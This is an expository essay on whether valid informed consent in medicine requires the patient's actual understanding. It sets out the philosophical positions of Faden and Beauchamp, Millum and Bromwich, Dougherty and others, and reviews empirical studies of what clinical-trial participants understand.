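# Does valid informed consent require actual understanding?

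## What consent changes and what it means to be informed

A person gives informed consent when, knowing what is proposed, they freely permit something that would otherwise wrong them, such as surgery or enrolment in a drug trial. Doctors have not always sought it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* quotes a Hippocratic instruction to "conceal most things from the patient", and describes an older medical ethos of trusting the doctor to know best. Informed consent displaced that ethos over the twentieth century. The Nuremberg Code, written in response to the Nazi experiments, made the voluntary consent of research subjects "absolutely essential". In the United States, missing or uninformed consent can now support a claim for negligence or battery.

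The word "informed" is still ambiguous. It can refer to what the doctor said or to what the patient understood, and these can easily differ.

Suppose Helen needs an operation on her thyroid gland. Her surgeon explains in plain words what the operation involves, its purpose, the alternatives, and the main risk, which is that damage to the nerve controlling her vocal cords could leave her permanently hoarse. The surgeon asks whether she has questions. She has none, and she signs the consent form. The operation goes well. Two days later, a nurse asks Helen what the main risk was, and she cannot say. Did the surgeon have her permission to operate?

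It is hard to name anything more the surgeon should have done. It is also odd to say Helen agreed to a risk if she had no idea she was running it.

### What a valid "yes" does

Cutting open someone's neck is ordinarily a grave wrong. Surgeons, like everyone else, have a duty not to do it, but consent lifts that duty. Tom Dougherty, in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (2020), defines valid consent as consent that successfully releases someone from a duty. Joseph Millum and Danielle Bromwich, in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* (2018), make the same point in terms of the consenting person's rights. They hold that a person's act is valid consent to a treatment if and only if, by that act, the person waives their right against it.

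Consent releases a particular person from a particular duty. In an example from Millum and Bromwich's later paper, *Informed Consent* (2021), Shannon asks Yusef whether she may kiss him and he says yes. Shannon no longer has a duty not to kiss him, but everyone else still does, and Shannon still may not cut his hair. Likewise, Helen's "yes", if it is valid, lets this surgeon operate on her thyroid but do nothing else to her.

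A "yes" can fail to be valid consent in more than one way. In an example of Dougherty's, an officer threatens a wrongly arrested man with further imprisonment unless he joins a research study, and the man joins. He has consented, but the threat makes his consent invalid, so the duty not to experiment on him still stands. Millum and Bromwich describe a patient who mishears his physician's request to draw his blood as a question about highway traffic and answers yes. Unlike the arrested man, this patient has not consented at all to what was asked.

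The distinction matters, even though neither man has released anybody from a duty, because "consent requires understanding" can mean two things. The first is that a person without some understanding has not consented at all, even if they appear to. The second is that a person can consent and still fail to change anyone's duties because they did not know enough. Accepting the first claim, for a bare minimum of understanding, does not commit anyone to a view about Helen and the nerve. The distinction is easy to miss because criminal lawyers, as Dougherty notes, commonly reserve "consent" for valid consent, and so would say that the threatened man did not consent.

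### Five conditions, and three things they separate

A common view in bioethics, which Dougherty takes from Tom Beauchamp, sets five conditions for valid consent. The person must have the capacity to understand and decide, the consent-seeker must disclose the relevant information, and the person must understand it. The person must also act voluntarily, free of coercion and the like, and must actually give consent, for example by signing a form or holding out an arm for an injection. Helen plainly meets four of these conditions. The validity of her consent depends on whether she meets the understanding condition, and on whether that condition is required in the form bioethicists usually give it.

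Not every list of the elements of informed consent includes understanding. *How to effectively obtain informed consent in trauma patients*, a systematic review, names competence (another word for capacity), disclosure and voluntariness as fundamental elements. It mentions understanding only as something the patient "should be able" to achieve. *Evaluating the quality of informed consent and contemporary clinical practices*, a study of doctors in South Africa, includes all five elements. It defines competence as the capacity to understand the information and comprehension as understanding it. These are different requirements, because a patient may be able to understand the information and still not do so.

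The trauma review gives a usual definition of capacity, the ability to understand information relevant to a decision and to appreciate the decision's reasonably foreseeable consequences. Courts apply their own tests. In one of Millum and Bromwich's cases, a sociable middle-aged man with undetected early-onset Alzheimer's disease cannot hold the relevant considerations in memory long enough to decide, however well someone explains them.

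Whether a person has the opportunity to understand depends on whoever seeks their consent. The consent-seeker must disclose the information in a form the person could grasp and give them time to think and a chance to ask questions. Millum and Bromwich point out that a researcher who recites a study's risks in English to someone she knows speaks only Spanish has not given him this opportunity. A doctor who uses Latin terms to hide a bad prognosis has not given it to the patient either.

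Understanding is a further matter, and a patient can have it without any disclosure. A specialist who develops the disease she treats may know everything relevant before her doctor tells her anything.

If being "informed" requires only capacity and opportunity, Helen was informed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more demanding formula as the typical one, in which the person consents after full disclosure and "understands fully all that has been disclosed". Hospitals may conflate the two readings in practice. Henry Bair's *Grammar of 'understanding' in informed consent* (2026) describes an institutional routine that organizes consent around the transfer of information and presumes that understanding follows adequate disclosure. That presumption overlooks cases like Helen's, in which disclosure is adequate but understanding does not follow.

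### Recalling, believing, appreciating

Whether Helen understood also depends on what understanding is. *An integrated conceptual framework for evaluating and improving 'understanding' in informed consent* reports that empirical researchers seem to have no agreed definition of the term, which makes the results of different studies hard to compare.

The nurse's question tested recall, which is the easiest thing to test but probably the least informative, since the validity of Helen's consent depends on her state of mind when she signed. She may have fully understood the risk and weighed it, then forgotten it after two days of anaesthetic and painkillers. A patient can also repeat the words "nerve damage" on request without understanding what they mean.

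Belief is more demanding. Millum and Bromwich describe Miguel, who has advanced lung cancer and joins an early-stage trial of an experimental vaccine. His oncologist gives him a full consent form, explains the important points and leaves time for questions. A week later, after the first injection, she asks whether the risks worry him. "Risks?" he says. He is sure it is safe because she is a doctor. He might well recall that the form had a page about risks, but he does not believe there are any.

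A person can also believe a fact in general but fail to appreciate that it applies to them. Someone may accept that some participants in a placebo-controlled trial receive an inactive substance, but not realize that he could be one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this among the things that participants often fail to appreciate even after a plain explanation.

Dougherty argues that for some purposes even requiring belief is too demanding. In his example, a nurse tells a patient that the physician will pass a tube down his throat and remove some cells from his stomach lining. The patient is convinced that the nurse is wrong, because last time the tube carried a camera, but he says he is happy to consent to either procedure. The nurse was right, so the patient has a false belief about what the physician is going to do, yet his consent to the biopsy is still valid. On Dougherty's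 account, he needed to be able to conceive of a biopsy so that he could permit one, and a person must likewise be able to conceive of the risks, benefits and alternatives. The example is persuasive because the patient explicitly agreed to both possibilities. Miguel never told his oncologist to go ahead whether or not the vaccine was dangerous.

### The act, and what surrounds it

Even if Helen never registered the risk, she knew that a surgeon was going to open her neck and operate on her thyroid. She understood the act, in the sense of having a basic grasp of what she was permitting. She lacked part of a second kind of understanding, that of risks and alternatives, which covers the act's purpose, its dangers and benefits, and the other options. Dougherty turns each kind of understanding into a possible requirement for valid consent. He calls the first the "Description Understanding Condition"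 and the second the "Context Understanding Condition", and a person can accept either one while rejecting the other.

Millum and Bromwich offer a quick way to distinguish what a proposed act is from further facts about it, such as its risks and purpose. If a researcher proposes to do X, you can sensibly ask what the risks of X are or why she wants to do it, but you can also sensibly agree to X without asking. If you still have to ask what X is, you cannot yet agree to it. The distinction is less clear than this test suggests, because the same act can be described in many ways. "Drawing your blood" could also be described as "drawing your blood in order to culture stem cells, with a risk of bruising and infection", which makes the purpose and risks part of the description of the act.

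### Who holds what

The most demanding position has two main sources. Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), treat valid consent as autonomous authorization, an intentional and uncontrolled act that a person performs with substantial understanding. Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill, on Dougherty's reading, reach a similar requirement by treating consent as successful communication between two parties. Millum and Bromwich use the name "standard view" for the claim that consent is invalid unless the consent-giver understands everything the consent-seeker must disclose. They find this view in the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and most of the scholarship. On a charitable reading, a rough idea of how likely and how bad the most common and most serious harms are would be enough.

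Millum and Bromwich reject the standard view, as do Gopal Sreenivasan and Tom Walker, who keep a substantial duty to disclose but require the consent-giver to understand much less than it does. In *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* (2011), Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer propose replacing autonomous authorization with a model based on whether the consent-seeker obtained the "yes" in fair circumstances. Dougherty accepts parts of several views. The last column of the table supposes that Helen never took in the risk of hoarseness.

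| Position | What the consent-giver must understand | Who holds it | Is Helen's consent valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of everything material | The act, its purpose, risks and benefits, and the alternatives | Faden and Beauchamp; Manson and O'Neill, as Dougherty reads them | No |
| Full disclosure, with understanding of the act only | That they are giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what act they are permitting | Millum and Bromwich; Sreenivasan and Walker in similar terms | Yes |
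| Fair circumstances, without a test of the mind | Comprehension is not a condition; fair treatment is | Miller and Wertheimer | Yes |
| Mixed view | Major risks and benefits and the alternatives; also, tentatively, the act. Some facts need disclosure but not understanding | Dougherty | Probably not, if hoarseness counts as a major risk |

Authors' actual views don't fit these rows exactly. David Wendler wrote a paper in 2009 on whether research participants must understand randomization, the assignment of treatments by chance. Dougherty cites it for the undemanding side because Wendler holds that researchers must disclose randomization but participants need not understand it. Millum and Bromwich cite the same paper for the demanding side because Wendler appears to require participants to understand whatever bears on their interests. Wendler can hold both views consistently. Dougherty also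 reports that everyone accepts some requirement to understand the act, but it is not obvious that Miller and Wertheimer do.

### Invalid consent and wrongful action

One might expect the surgeon to have acted wrongly if Helen's consent was invalid, and rightly if it was valid. Neither inference is safe.

Miller and Wertheimer describe a woman who says yes to a request to borrow her lawn blower because she mishears it as a request for her lawn mower. She would have refused to lend the blower. The borrower, who has no reason to suspect a mistake, takes it and does nothing wrong. Miller and Wertheimer conclude that what matters morally is whether he was justified in taking it, however we describe her "yes". Millum and Bromwich agree that he was justified but deny that this makes validity unimportant. If he had asked to keep the blower, she would have cause to ask for it back once the mistake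 came out, which she would not have if her consent had been valid. They make a similar point about the man with undetected Alzheimer's disease, whose doctor may be justified in treating him even though his consent is invalid.

Both of those people act on an innocent mistake. Dougherty imagines a case without one, in which a medic finds a refugee trapped in a ruined shelter and they share no language. The medic uses gestures to convey the idea of moving him, but not that the move might paralyse him or that there are other options. The refugee gives a thumbs-up. Dougherty holds that this consent is invalid and that the medic cannot rely on it. Moving the refugee may still be right, but the justification has to come from his best interests, as it would if he were unconscious.

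Consent may also be valid when it would be wrong to act on it. Millum and Bromwich describe Billy, who has epilepsy that drugs do not control and is about to join an early trial of a brain implant. The doctor explains everything, but Billy stares out of the window, barely skims the form and asks no questions. He does understand that surgeons will open his skull and put something inside. On Millum and Bromwich's account, his consent can be valid, though they agree that it may be wrong to enrol him. The wrong, they argue, lies in breaching a separate professional duty to help people decide well, which becomes stricter as the stakes rise. Being sure that nobody should operate on Billy is therefore not enough to show that his consent is invalid, just as being sure that the medic should move the refugee is not enough to show that the thumbs-up is valid consent.

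A refusal requires far less understanding than consent does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a competent patient who refuses a safe and urgent operation because of a simple factual misunderstanding, with no time left to correct him. Medical practice still forbids forcing the operation on him. *Contentment is not consent*, a law article that draws on Dougherty, explains this asymmetry by saying that someone who refuses is declining to have a legal power exercised over them more than exercising one themselves. If Helen had refused while knowing just as little about the nerve, the surgeon could have tried to explain again but could not have operated.

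## The case that valid consent requires understanding

No matter how little Helen knew, her refusal would have bound the surgeon. Anyone who thinks her consent was invalid therefore has to explain why consent requires more understanding than refusal. Philosophers have appealed to her autonomy, her need to protect herself, what it takes for two people to communicate, and the purpose of telling her anything at all. The appeal to autonomy has been the most influential.

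### Autonomous authorization

In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*, Faden and Beauchamp (1986) hold that a person acts autonomously only if she acts intentionally, understands what she is doing, and is free of other people's control. In the chapter *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, they define consent as an autonomous action by which a patient or research subject authorizes a professional to do something.

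A person can go along with a plan without authorizing it. In one example, John submits to his doctor's orders much as a child submits to a spanking from the school principal. He does not use any authority of his own to permit the treatment. Someone who authorizes an operation gives the surgeon the right to perform it and takes on some of the responsibility for what follows, and she must understand that she is doing so.

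From this account one can build an argument that valid consent requires understanding:

1. The purpose of requiring consent is to let people decide autonomously what others may do to them.
2. A decision is autonomous only if the person substantially understands what she is authorizing.
3. So a "yes" from someone who lacks substantial understanding does not serve the purpose of consent, and it is not valid.

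The argument requires only substantial understanding because nobody has complete understanding. In an encyclopedia entry on the meaning and elements of informed consent, Beauchamp and Faden (1995) observe that a standard of "full disclosure and complete understanding" would make informed consent impossible to obtain. But if a signature were enough, consent would be too easy to obtain to have moral significance. In the *Respect for Autonomy* chapter of their textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, Beauchamp and Childress add that an act is either intentional or not, whereas understanding and freedom from control come in degrees. People's actions are rarely, if ever, fully autonomous, so a theory that required full autonomy would have little practical use. Rebecca Walker (2008), in *Medical Ethics Needs a New View of Autonomy*, describes Beauchamp and Childress as looking for criteria that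 "normal choosers" can easily meet.

Beauchamp and Childress say that how much understanding counts as substantial depends on the decision, and they admit that the line may appear arbitrary. Beauchamp and Faden are more definite. They say the patient must understand the material risks, meaning those that a reasonable patient needs to understand to choose among the alternatives. Helen probably falls short of this standard, since she missed the risk of permanent hoarseness, which was the main risk of the operation. If she had missed only a remote chance of an itchy scar, she would probably meet it. Many cases will fall in between, and under this theory they are matters of judgement.

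Beauchamp and Childress apply the standard strictly to a person who signs a consent form without reading it. She may autonomously place her trust in her doctor, but they deny that she has autonomously authorized the procedure, because she lacks material information about it.

### Two senses of "informed consent"

Hospitals and courts often use "informed consent" to mean permission that satisfies the institution's rules, rather than an autonomous act. Faden and Beauchamp call this "effective consent" and show that a person can satisfy the rules without consenting autonomously, or consent autonomously without satisfying the rules.

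In one example, Carol and Martie are nineteen-year-old twins. Martie has only one kidney and urgently needs a transplant after a car accident. Carol, who has had years to think about this situation, talks to the transplant team and to friends and agrees to donate. But nobody under twenty-one can legally consent to surgery in her state, and her parents, who were in Nepal at the time, sue the hospital. Carol autonomously authorized the operation, but her consent was not legally effective.

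Faden and Beauchamp find the reverse in a North Carolina statute. Under it, a signed form counted as valid consent as long as a reasonable person would have understood the information, even if the patient did not. The form also counted if nobody had told the patient anything, as long as a reasonable person would have agreed after hearing the facts. This statute would probably have protected Helen's surgeon.

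Many doctors have also thought of consent mainly as their own act of disclosing information. Beauchamp and Faden cite a 1982 survey that asked American doctors what the term meant to them. Only 26 percent said it had to do with the patient giving permission or agreeing to treatment.

Faden and Beauchamp use autonomous authorization as the benchmark for judging institutional rules. Other things being equal, one set of rules is better than another if it produces more autonomous authorizations, turns away fewer people like Carol, and accepts fewer consents like Helen's. They also think rules must be fair to professionals and workable in a busy hospital, so acceptable rules may depart a long way from the benchmark, though anyone who defends a departure has to justify it.

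This leaves a gap in the argument. Valid consent, meaning consent that releases someone from a duty, is not the same as effective consent, nor is it autonomous authorization by definition. Faden and Beauchamp describe their analysis of informed consent as a purely logical task. It may show that Helen did not autonomously authorize the operation, but showing that the surgeon still had a duty not to operate requires the further moral claim that only an autonomous authorization can lift that duty. The purpose of consent does not settle whether that claim is true, because an act can fall short of its purpose and still have its usual effect. For example, elections exist so that citizens can make a considered choice, but a ballot counts even if the voter knows nothing about the candidates.

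### Whether ignorance makes a choice less one's own

The second premise may also be false. James Stacey Taylor (2024) argues in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance* that neither ignorance nor false belief makes a decision less autonomous. He uses "autonomy" to mean self-direction.

Taylor sets out the case against his own position with an example from Dougherty's earlier work. Candace asks Courtney to store some antique skis. Courtney refuses to store anything that once belonged to a dictator, and these skis belonged to Stalin. If Candace knows this and keeps quiet, Courtney's agreement is not autonomous. Now suppose that Candace doesn't know either. Courtney's state of mind is the same as before. An opponent could therefore conclude that her agreement is still not autonomous, and that the problem in the first case was Courtney's ignorance, not Candace's deception.

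Taylor replies with the story of Seamus, who grew up in Scotland, knew raccoons only from cartoons, and thought they were a few inches long. When he first saw real ones in America, he called the police to report monstrous raccoons. He was badly mistaken, but the decision to call was his own. His belief was false because of how big raccoons are, and Taylor denies that the size of raccoons can determine whether Seamus directed his own actions.

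Taylor still has to explain why deception undermines autonomy, and does so by comparing three doctors. Each prescribes a blood pressure drug that can cause erectile dysfunction to a patient who would refuse it if he knew. The first doctor knows and lies because she has decided that he should take the drug, which takes the decision away from him. The second does not know about the side effect and passes on the facts as she understands them, so her patient's decision remains his own. The third knows, but out of laziness gives her patient a list of side effects that omits this one. She does not care whether he takes the drug and would tell him the truth if he asked. Taylor holds that this patient is autonomous too, because his doctor was not trying to control him.

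Taylor also points out that people constantly make choices that one more fact would have changed. Someone might pay for a brand-name medicine without knowing that her insurance would have covered an identical generic. It would be odd to say her purchase was not autonomous.

The raccoon argument is weaker than it looks. Taylor already accepts that a patient's autonomy can depend on something external, his doctor's intentions, because those intentions concern the patient's own beliefs. But the accuracy of Helen's beliefs about the operation also concerns her beliefs. Faden and Beauchamp could also reply that by autonomy they never meant self-direction alone. They count understanding as part of autonomous action, and the case of Seamus, who directed himself without knowing what he was doing, shows why someone might include it. The generic medicine is a better example because it shows that not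 every gap in a person's knowledge can matter, though that is consistent with a theory that requires only substantial understanding.

According to Taylor, Arnon Keren and Ori Lev hold the intermediate view that false beliefs compromise autonomy but ignorance does not. On this view, Miguel, who is sure that the experimental vaccine is safe, is less autonomous than Helen if she has no belief about the nerve. False belief and ignorance are hard to distinguish in practice, because a patient who has not registered any danger will usually assume that there isn't one.

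Taylor thinks that ignorance can prevent a patient from consenting, even though it leaves her autonomy intact. Suppose a patient believes for religious reasons that nobody should intentionally break human skin. Her doctor proposes a biopsy of a growth on her lungs. She agrees because she thinks this means a tube down her throat, and the doctor does not realize that she has misunderstood. She wakes up to find that he has cut her open. Taylor says that she made her own decision but did not consent to the incision. When people consent, they assume that the world is a certain way, and if they are wrong about a deal-breaker, the attempt fails. He thinks that ignorance of better alternatives, however, does not defeat consent. On Taylor's reading, Dougherty would say that the biopsy patient did consent.

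If Taylor is right, whether Helen's consent is valid seems to depend on what she cares about. Her consent is invalid if she sings for a living and would never have risked her voice, but valid if she would have gone ahead anyway, even though she understands the same amount in both cases. Taylor's condition is therefore not quite a requirement to understand, because a patient who knows almost nothing can meet it as long as none of the facts she missed is a deal-breaker.

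It is also a harsh condition. Taylor holds that Courtney has not consented to store the skis, even when nobody knows who owned them. By the same reasoning, volunteers in a drug trial would not have consented if the drug turned out to carry a risk that would have put them off, unless they had also agreed to take unknown risks. Many people would find that hard to accept.

### Protecting oneself

A different argument starts from what Helen stands to lose:

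1. Consent lets people protect what matters to them from what others might do.
2. They can use it for this only if they grasp the facts that bear on what matters to them.
3. So consent without that grasp is not valid.

Millum and Bromwich distinguish two versions of the view that valid consent requires understanding. On the "interests view", which they attribute to David Wendler and Christine Grady, a research participant must understand every truth about the study that is relevant to his interests. On the "inducements view", a version of which they attribute to Faden and Beauchamp, he must understand every truth that he would consider relevant to his decision. The two views usually require him to understand the same truths. For example, a serious side effect bears on his interests, and he is also likely to consider it relevant to his decision.

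The inducements view and the interests view can, however, require a participant to understand different things. Suppose a tobacco company is funding a trial of a new blood pressure pill, and Daniel joins without realizing this. The source of the money makes no difference to his health or his finances, but his father died of lung cancer, and Daniel would never have joined if he had known. Only the inducements view requires him to understand who is funding the trial, unless "interests" is broad enough to include his feelings about tobacco companies. Now suppose that the pill also carries a small risk of kidney damage. Daniel thinks he is indestructible and would give the risk no weight, so only the interests view requires him to understand it.

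The interests view makes it hard to explain why informed consent should be required even when requiring it is worse for the person's health, a question the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises about informed consent in general. If consent were only a way of protecting a patient's interests, a doctor who could protect them better without asking would have no reason to ask. The inducements view makes the requirement easier to explain because it starts from what the patient herself would take into account. Neither view accounts well for undiscovered dangers. These may matter a great deal to a volunteer, but as Millum and Bromwich point out, his ignorance of them does not seem to invalidate his consent.

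Another problem with the second premise is that people can get a good deal of protection without understanding the facts in detail. Dougherty considers patients who try to follow an explanation and fail. Such a patient may not understand what a side effect is, but she can still know that there are some, roughly how likely they are, and roughly how bad. Dougherty thinks that if she wants to go ahead on that basis, she can sometimes take responsibility for what she has not understood, and her consent may then be valid. He claims this only for some facts.

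An opportunity to understand is not enough to protect everyone, because it works only for people who know that they have missed something. Helen had a plain explanation and a chance to ask questions, so she had the means to look after her voice. Miguel had the same chance, but it didn't help him because he thought he had nothing to ask.

Miguel's case is a strong reason for doctors to check what their patients have understood, but a weaker reason to treat the consent of everyone like him as invalid. Doing so protects people from procedures they would have refused, but it also blocks procedures they want and would still want after a better explanation. If Helen's "yes" does not count, the surgeon lacks permission for an operation she needs and may well have chosen anyway, so concern for her interests doesn't clearly favour that result.

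### Consent as successful communication

Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill, in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), start from the exchange between the two parties. As Dougherty summarizes them, valid consent presupposes a meeting of minds, in which one party understands what the other has to disclose. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Consent requires successful communication between the person who asks and the person who agrees.
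2. The person who asks has to communicate the nature of the act, its purpose, risks and benefits, and the alternatives.
3. Communication succeeds only if the other person takes in what is said.
4. So if the consent-giver has not taken in all of this, the consent is not valid.

This explains well why the patient who thought he was answering a question about highway traffic had not agreed to a blood test. It also gives disclosure a larger role than Faden and Beauchamp do. They hold that a specialist who develops the disease she treats can authorize treatment even if her doctor tells her nothing. If valid consent requires the doctor to communicate the relevant facts, her own knowledge is not enough.

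The difficulty is in showing that all of the communication must succeed, not just some of it. Helen understood the surgeon's request and answered it, but she did not take in the warning about the nerve. It is not obvious why missing the warning should invalidate her answer to the request. If a neighbour asks to borrow a ladder and mentions that he may return it late, an owner who only half listens and says yes has still lent him the ladder.

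Millum and Bromwich also think of consent as communication, but they reach a much less demanding conclusion. They hold that the two parties must share an understanding of what the consent allows one to do to the other. Helen and her surgeon agreed on that. Someone who sides with Manson and O'Neill could object that the request and the warning were one message, because the surgeon was asking to perform an operation with a particular risk. This objection is fair when the risk is so great that it changes what kind of thing the surgeon is proposing, as it might if the operation would almost certainly destroy Helen's voice. The objection is weaker for a risk that most thyroid patients would accept.

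### Whether disclosure would otherwise be pointless

Alexander Capron, whom Millum and Bromwich quote, argues that comprehension is plainly essential to informed consent because disclosure "would otherwise be pointless". Doctors disclose risks so that patients will understand them and consider them when deciding. If the patient does not understand, the disclosure has failed, and Capron infers that the consent is not truly informed.

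Capron's premise is plausible as a claim about disclosure in general, since nobody would bother to explain operations if patients never understood the explanations. But it does not follow that a patient must understand a particular disclosure for their consent to be valid. Governments publish laws so that people can find out what the law is. Publication would be pointless if nobody ever read the laws, but a published law still binds someone who has not read it.

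Capron also assumes that disclosure has no point apart from comprehension. Millum and Bromwich hold instead that its main purpose is to stop the person asking for consent from controlling the decision by withholding information. A surgeon who tells Helen about the nerve has not controlled her in this way, even if she doesn't take it in. Even if comprehension matters more, Capron needs an argument for ruling out this other purpose.

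His point is more convincing as a criticism of routine practice. It would be fair to call a hospital's explanations and consent forms pointless if most patients learned nothing from them, even if a few understood every word.

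## How much people who give consent understand

Researchers have been testing what people learn from consent forms and discussions since at least 1980. They have found that most people learn something, but that many patients, like Helen, miss something important even after a fair explanation.

In 1999, researchers at three affiliated hospitals in Boston began sending a questionnaire to adults with cancer who had just agreed to join a trial. Of 287 patients, 207 replied, typically about 16 days after signing. Almost half reported discussions lasting an hour or more, most said they did not sign at the first meeting, and 93 percent said they had enough chance to ask questions. Even so, 29 percent wrongly agreed that the trial treatment was already proven to be the best for their type of cancer, and another 40 percent were unsure. Sixty-three percent did not recognize that the trial carried risks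 beyond those of standard treatment.

The patients knew much more about their rights. All but two of the 204 who answered knew they could have refused to join. In the trials that assigned treatments randomly, 48 of the 53 who answered knew about the random assignment.

The questionnaire, called the Quality of Informed Consent (QuIC), tests patients' knowledge by having them mark statements "agree", "disagree" or "unsure". Patients then rate their own understanding. Out of 100, the average knowledge score was 78 and the median self-rating was 89. Many of the statements that patients got wrong were about how a trial differs from ordinary treatment.

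The researchers did not observe the consent discussions, so they could not tell whether patients who missed the added risk had failed to take it in or had never been told about it. Some of the doctors may have explained it badly. 61 of the staff who sought consent answered the same questions in the way they thought a fully informed patient should. Only 46 percent of them agreed that the main reason for cancer trials is to help future patients, compared with 75 percent of the patients.

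### Results from many trials

*Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) pooled 103 studies covering 135 groups of participants, mostly adult patients and parents of child patients. The last column of the table gives the 95% confidence interval, which shows how uncertain each pooled figure is.

| What participants had to know | Share who knew it | 95% confidence interval |
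|---|---|---|
| They could withdraw at any time | 75.8% | 70.6–80.3% |
| Taking part was voluntary | 74.7% | 67.9–80.5% |
| The potential benefits | 74.0% | 65.0–81.3% |
| The purpose of the study | 69.6% | 63.5–75.1% |
| The potential risks and side effects | 67.0% | 57.4–75.4% |
| The name of at least one risk | 54.9% | 43.3–65.0% |
| What a placebo is | 53.3% | 38.4–67.6% |
| What randomization is | 52.1% | 41.3–62.7% |

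In any one group, the share of people who understand every item cannot be larger than the share who understand the hardest item. If valid consent requires understanding every item, at most about half of trial participants would meet the requirement.

The results also depend on how researchers test understanding. Participants were less likely to show they understood the study's purpose or their right to withdraw when they had to answer in their own words than when they chose from a list. Tam and colleagues suggest that lists lead researchers to overestimate understanding, because people can pick the right answer without thinking the matter through.

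Tam and colleagues found no improvement in participants' understanding of any item over thirty years. They suggest that understanding may already be as high as it can go, that trials may have become harder to explain, or that researchers may not have tried hard enough. They also admit that their analysis may have been too weak to detect a real improvement.

Pietrzykowski and Smilowska (2021), in *The reality of informed consent*, reviewed 14 studies that had published their questionnaires. They conclude that only a small minority of patients understood randomization, placebos and risks, but their figures vary too much to support this. The share who understood randomization ranged from 10 percent in an Argentine study of rheumatology patients to 96 percent in one group of American volunteers for an HIV vaccine trial.

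The gap between knowing one's rights and knowing the risks also appears in *Informed consent in oncology clinical trials* (Schumacher, Sikov and colleagues, 2017), a study of 50 American cancer patients that Pietrzykowski and Smilowska include in their review. Ninety percent of the patients knew that they could withdraw, but only 20 percent answered correctly about risk.

Nearly all of these studies tested people in trials, whereas Helen was having an ordinary operation. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska think ordinary patients probably understand less, because researchers may explain things more thoroughly than busy doctors do. That is plausible, but they have no measurements to support it. Patients like Helen also have less to understand, because they don't need to know about placebos or randomization.

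### Confidence and memory

In *Understanding Informed Consent*, Tănase, Cosoroabă and colleagues (2026) tested how well doctors can gauge patients' understanding by asking whether they have understood. They recruited 275 Romanian adults through Facebook, WhatsApp and email. The participants read about an imaginary diagnostic procedure, answered eight multiple-choice questions, and rated their own understanding from one to five. On average, they scored 6.81 out of 8 and rated their understanding at 4.22.

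The correlation between participants' ratings of their own understanding and their test scores was 0.35, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In the Boston survey it was 0.25. A patient who says she has understood is therefore somewhat more likely to have done so, but her doctor can't rely on her word. Tănase and colleagues say that patients often overestimate their understanding, but their figures don't show this, because a rating out of five can't be compared directly with a score out of eight. We also can't infer much about patients in general from the high scores, because the participants were mostly young and well educated, and none were about to have surgery.

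Surveys of trial participants alone miss the people who declined, who may feel they understood less than those who agreed. *Knowledge and understanding of information after taking decision to participate or not* covers men whose doctors had invited them to join a trial comparing surgery with radiotherapy for prostate cancer. Men who declined rated their understanding lower on every item than men who agreed, although the difference was statistically significant on only four.

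Memory is a bigger problem. Some of the studies that Tam and colleagues pooled tested people within an hour of the consent discussion, and others tested them years later. *Research participants' perceptions and views on consent for biobank research* describes an American genomic study in which 25 percent of participants did not recall signing a consent form. Like Helen when the nurse questioned her, they may have forgotten. A wrong answer days or months later is therefore weak evidence about what someone understood when they consented. A right answer is not conclusive either, since the person may have learned the fact afterwards.

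But forgetting probably does not explain most of the wrong answers. Tam and colleagues found that participants who took the test later were less likely to be able to name a risk or understand confidentiality, but found no such effect on the other items. In the Boston survey, patients who answered later did not score lower.

### The therapeutic misconception

Many of the mistakes in the Boston survey were similar, in that patients tended to think of the trial as treatment their doctors had chosen for them. Researchers call this the therapeutic misconception, the mistaken belief that research is designed around the participant's own care. In ordinary care, a doctor picks the treatment that seems best for the patient, but a randomized trial assigns treatment by chance, and its main aim is to learn how to help future patients.

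*Trusting relationships between patients with non-curative cancer and healthcare professionals*, an interview study, gives examples of patients who misunderstood random assignment. A staff member recalled patients who agreed to join a trial and then asked, "Which treatment are you going to pick for me?" Another patient knew a computer would make a random selection, but believed staff would enter details of his condition and the computer would work out which treatment suited him.

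Researchers often measure the misconception with multiple-choice questions. In two experiments, *Experimenting with modifications to consent forms in comparative effectiveness research* tested several versions of a consent form and asked readers how the trial would decide each patient's treatment. Depending on the version, between 22 and 48 percent answered that a doctor would choose whatever seemed best for the patient. In the first experiment, 94 percent of those who misunderstood both this and what the trial was testing were willing to enrol a family member, compared with 65 percent of those who got both right. Misunderstanding may make people more willing to agree, although people already keen to enrol may have read less carefully.

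People can answer these questions correctly and still have the misconception. The correct answer in those experiments was that a computer would assign patients at random, and the patient who expected the computer to consider his condition might well have chosen it. People can also be marked wrong when they are not. Some of the Boston patients were receiving standard treatment as the comparison group in their trial. When they said that their trial carried no extra risk, they were probably thinking of their own treatment, and they may have been right about that.

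Researchers also define therapeutic misconception in different ways. Tam and colleagues report that 62.4 percent of participants did not have it, but they count everyone who knew that success was uncertain. That would include a patient who still believed that her doctor chose the drug for her.

### What helps, and whom it helps

In *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026) examined whether better forms improve understanding. They took a 21-page form from a real trial of a stroke-prevention drug and made two shorter versions: a 14-page one with shorter sentences, simpler words and tables of risks, and a three-page one based on a template from the US Food and Drug Administration. They randomly assigned 334 American adults to read one of the three forms as if they were patients, then tested them without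 letting them look back at it.

Readers of the 14-page form got 79.3 percent of the questions right, compared with 65.7 percent for the original and 69.3 percent for the three-page version. The gain over the original was about two more correct answers out of fourteen. The improvement was larger for risk: 68.2 percent of readers of the 14-page form could name the drug's most common risk, compared with 31.1 percent of readers of the original. The figures for randomization were 73.8 and 57.3 percent. The three-page form did not do significantly better overall than the original, so making a form as short as possible does not seem to be enough to improve understanding.

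Almost a third of the people who read the best form could not name the most common risk, even though they took the test right after reading. Unlike real patients, they could not discuss the form with anyone, but they also had no illness to distract them. Feeling informed was again a poor guide to understanding, since 93 percent of those who read the original form felt well informed despite getting about a third of the questions wrong.

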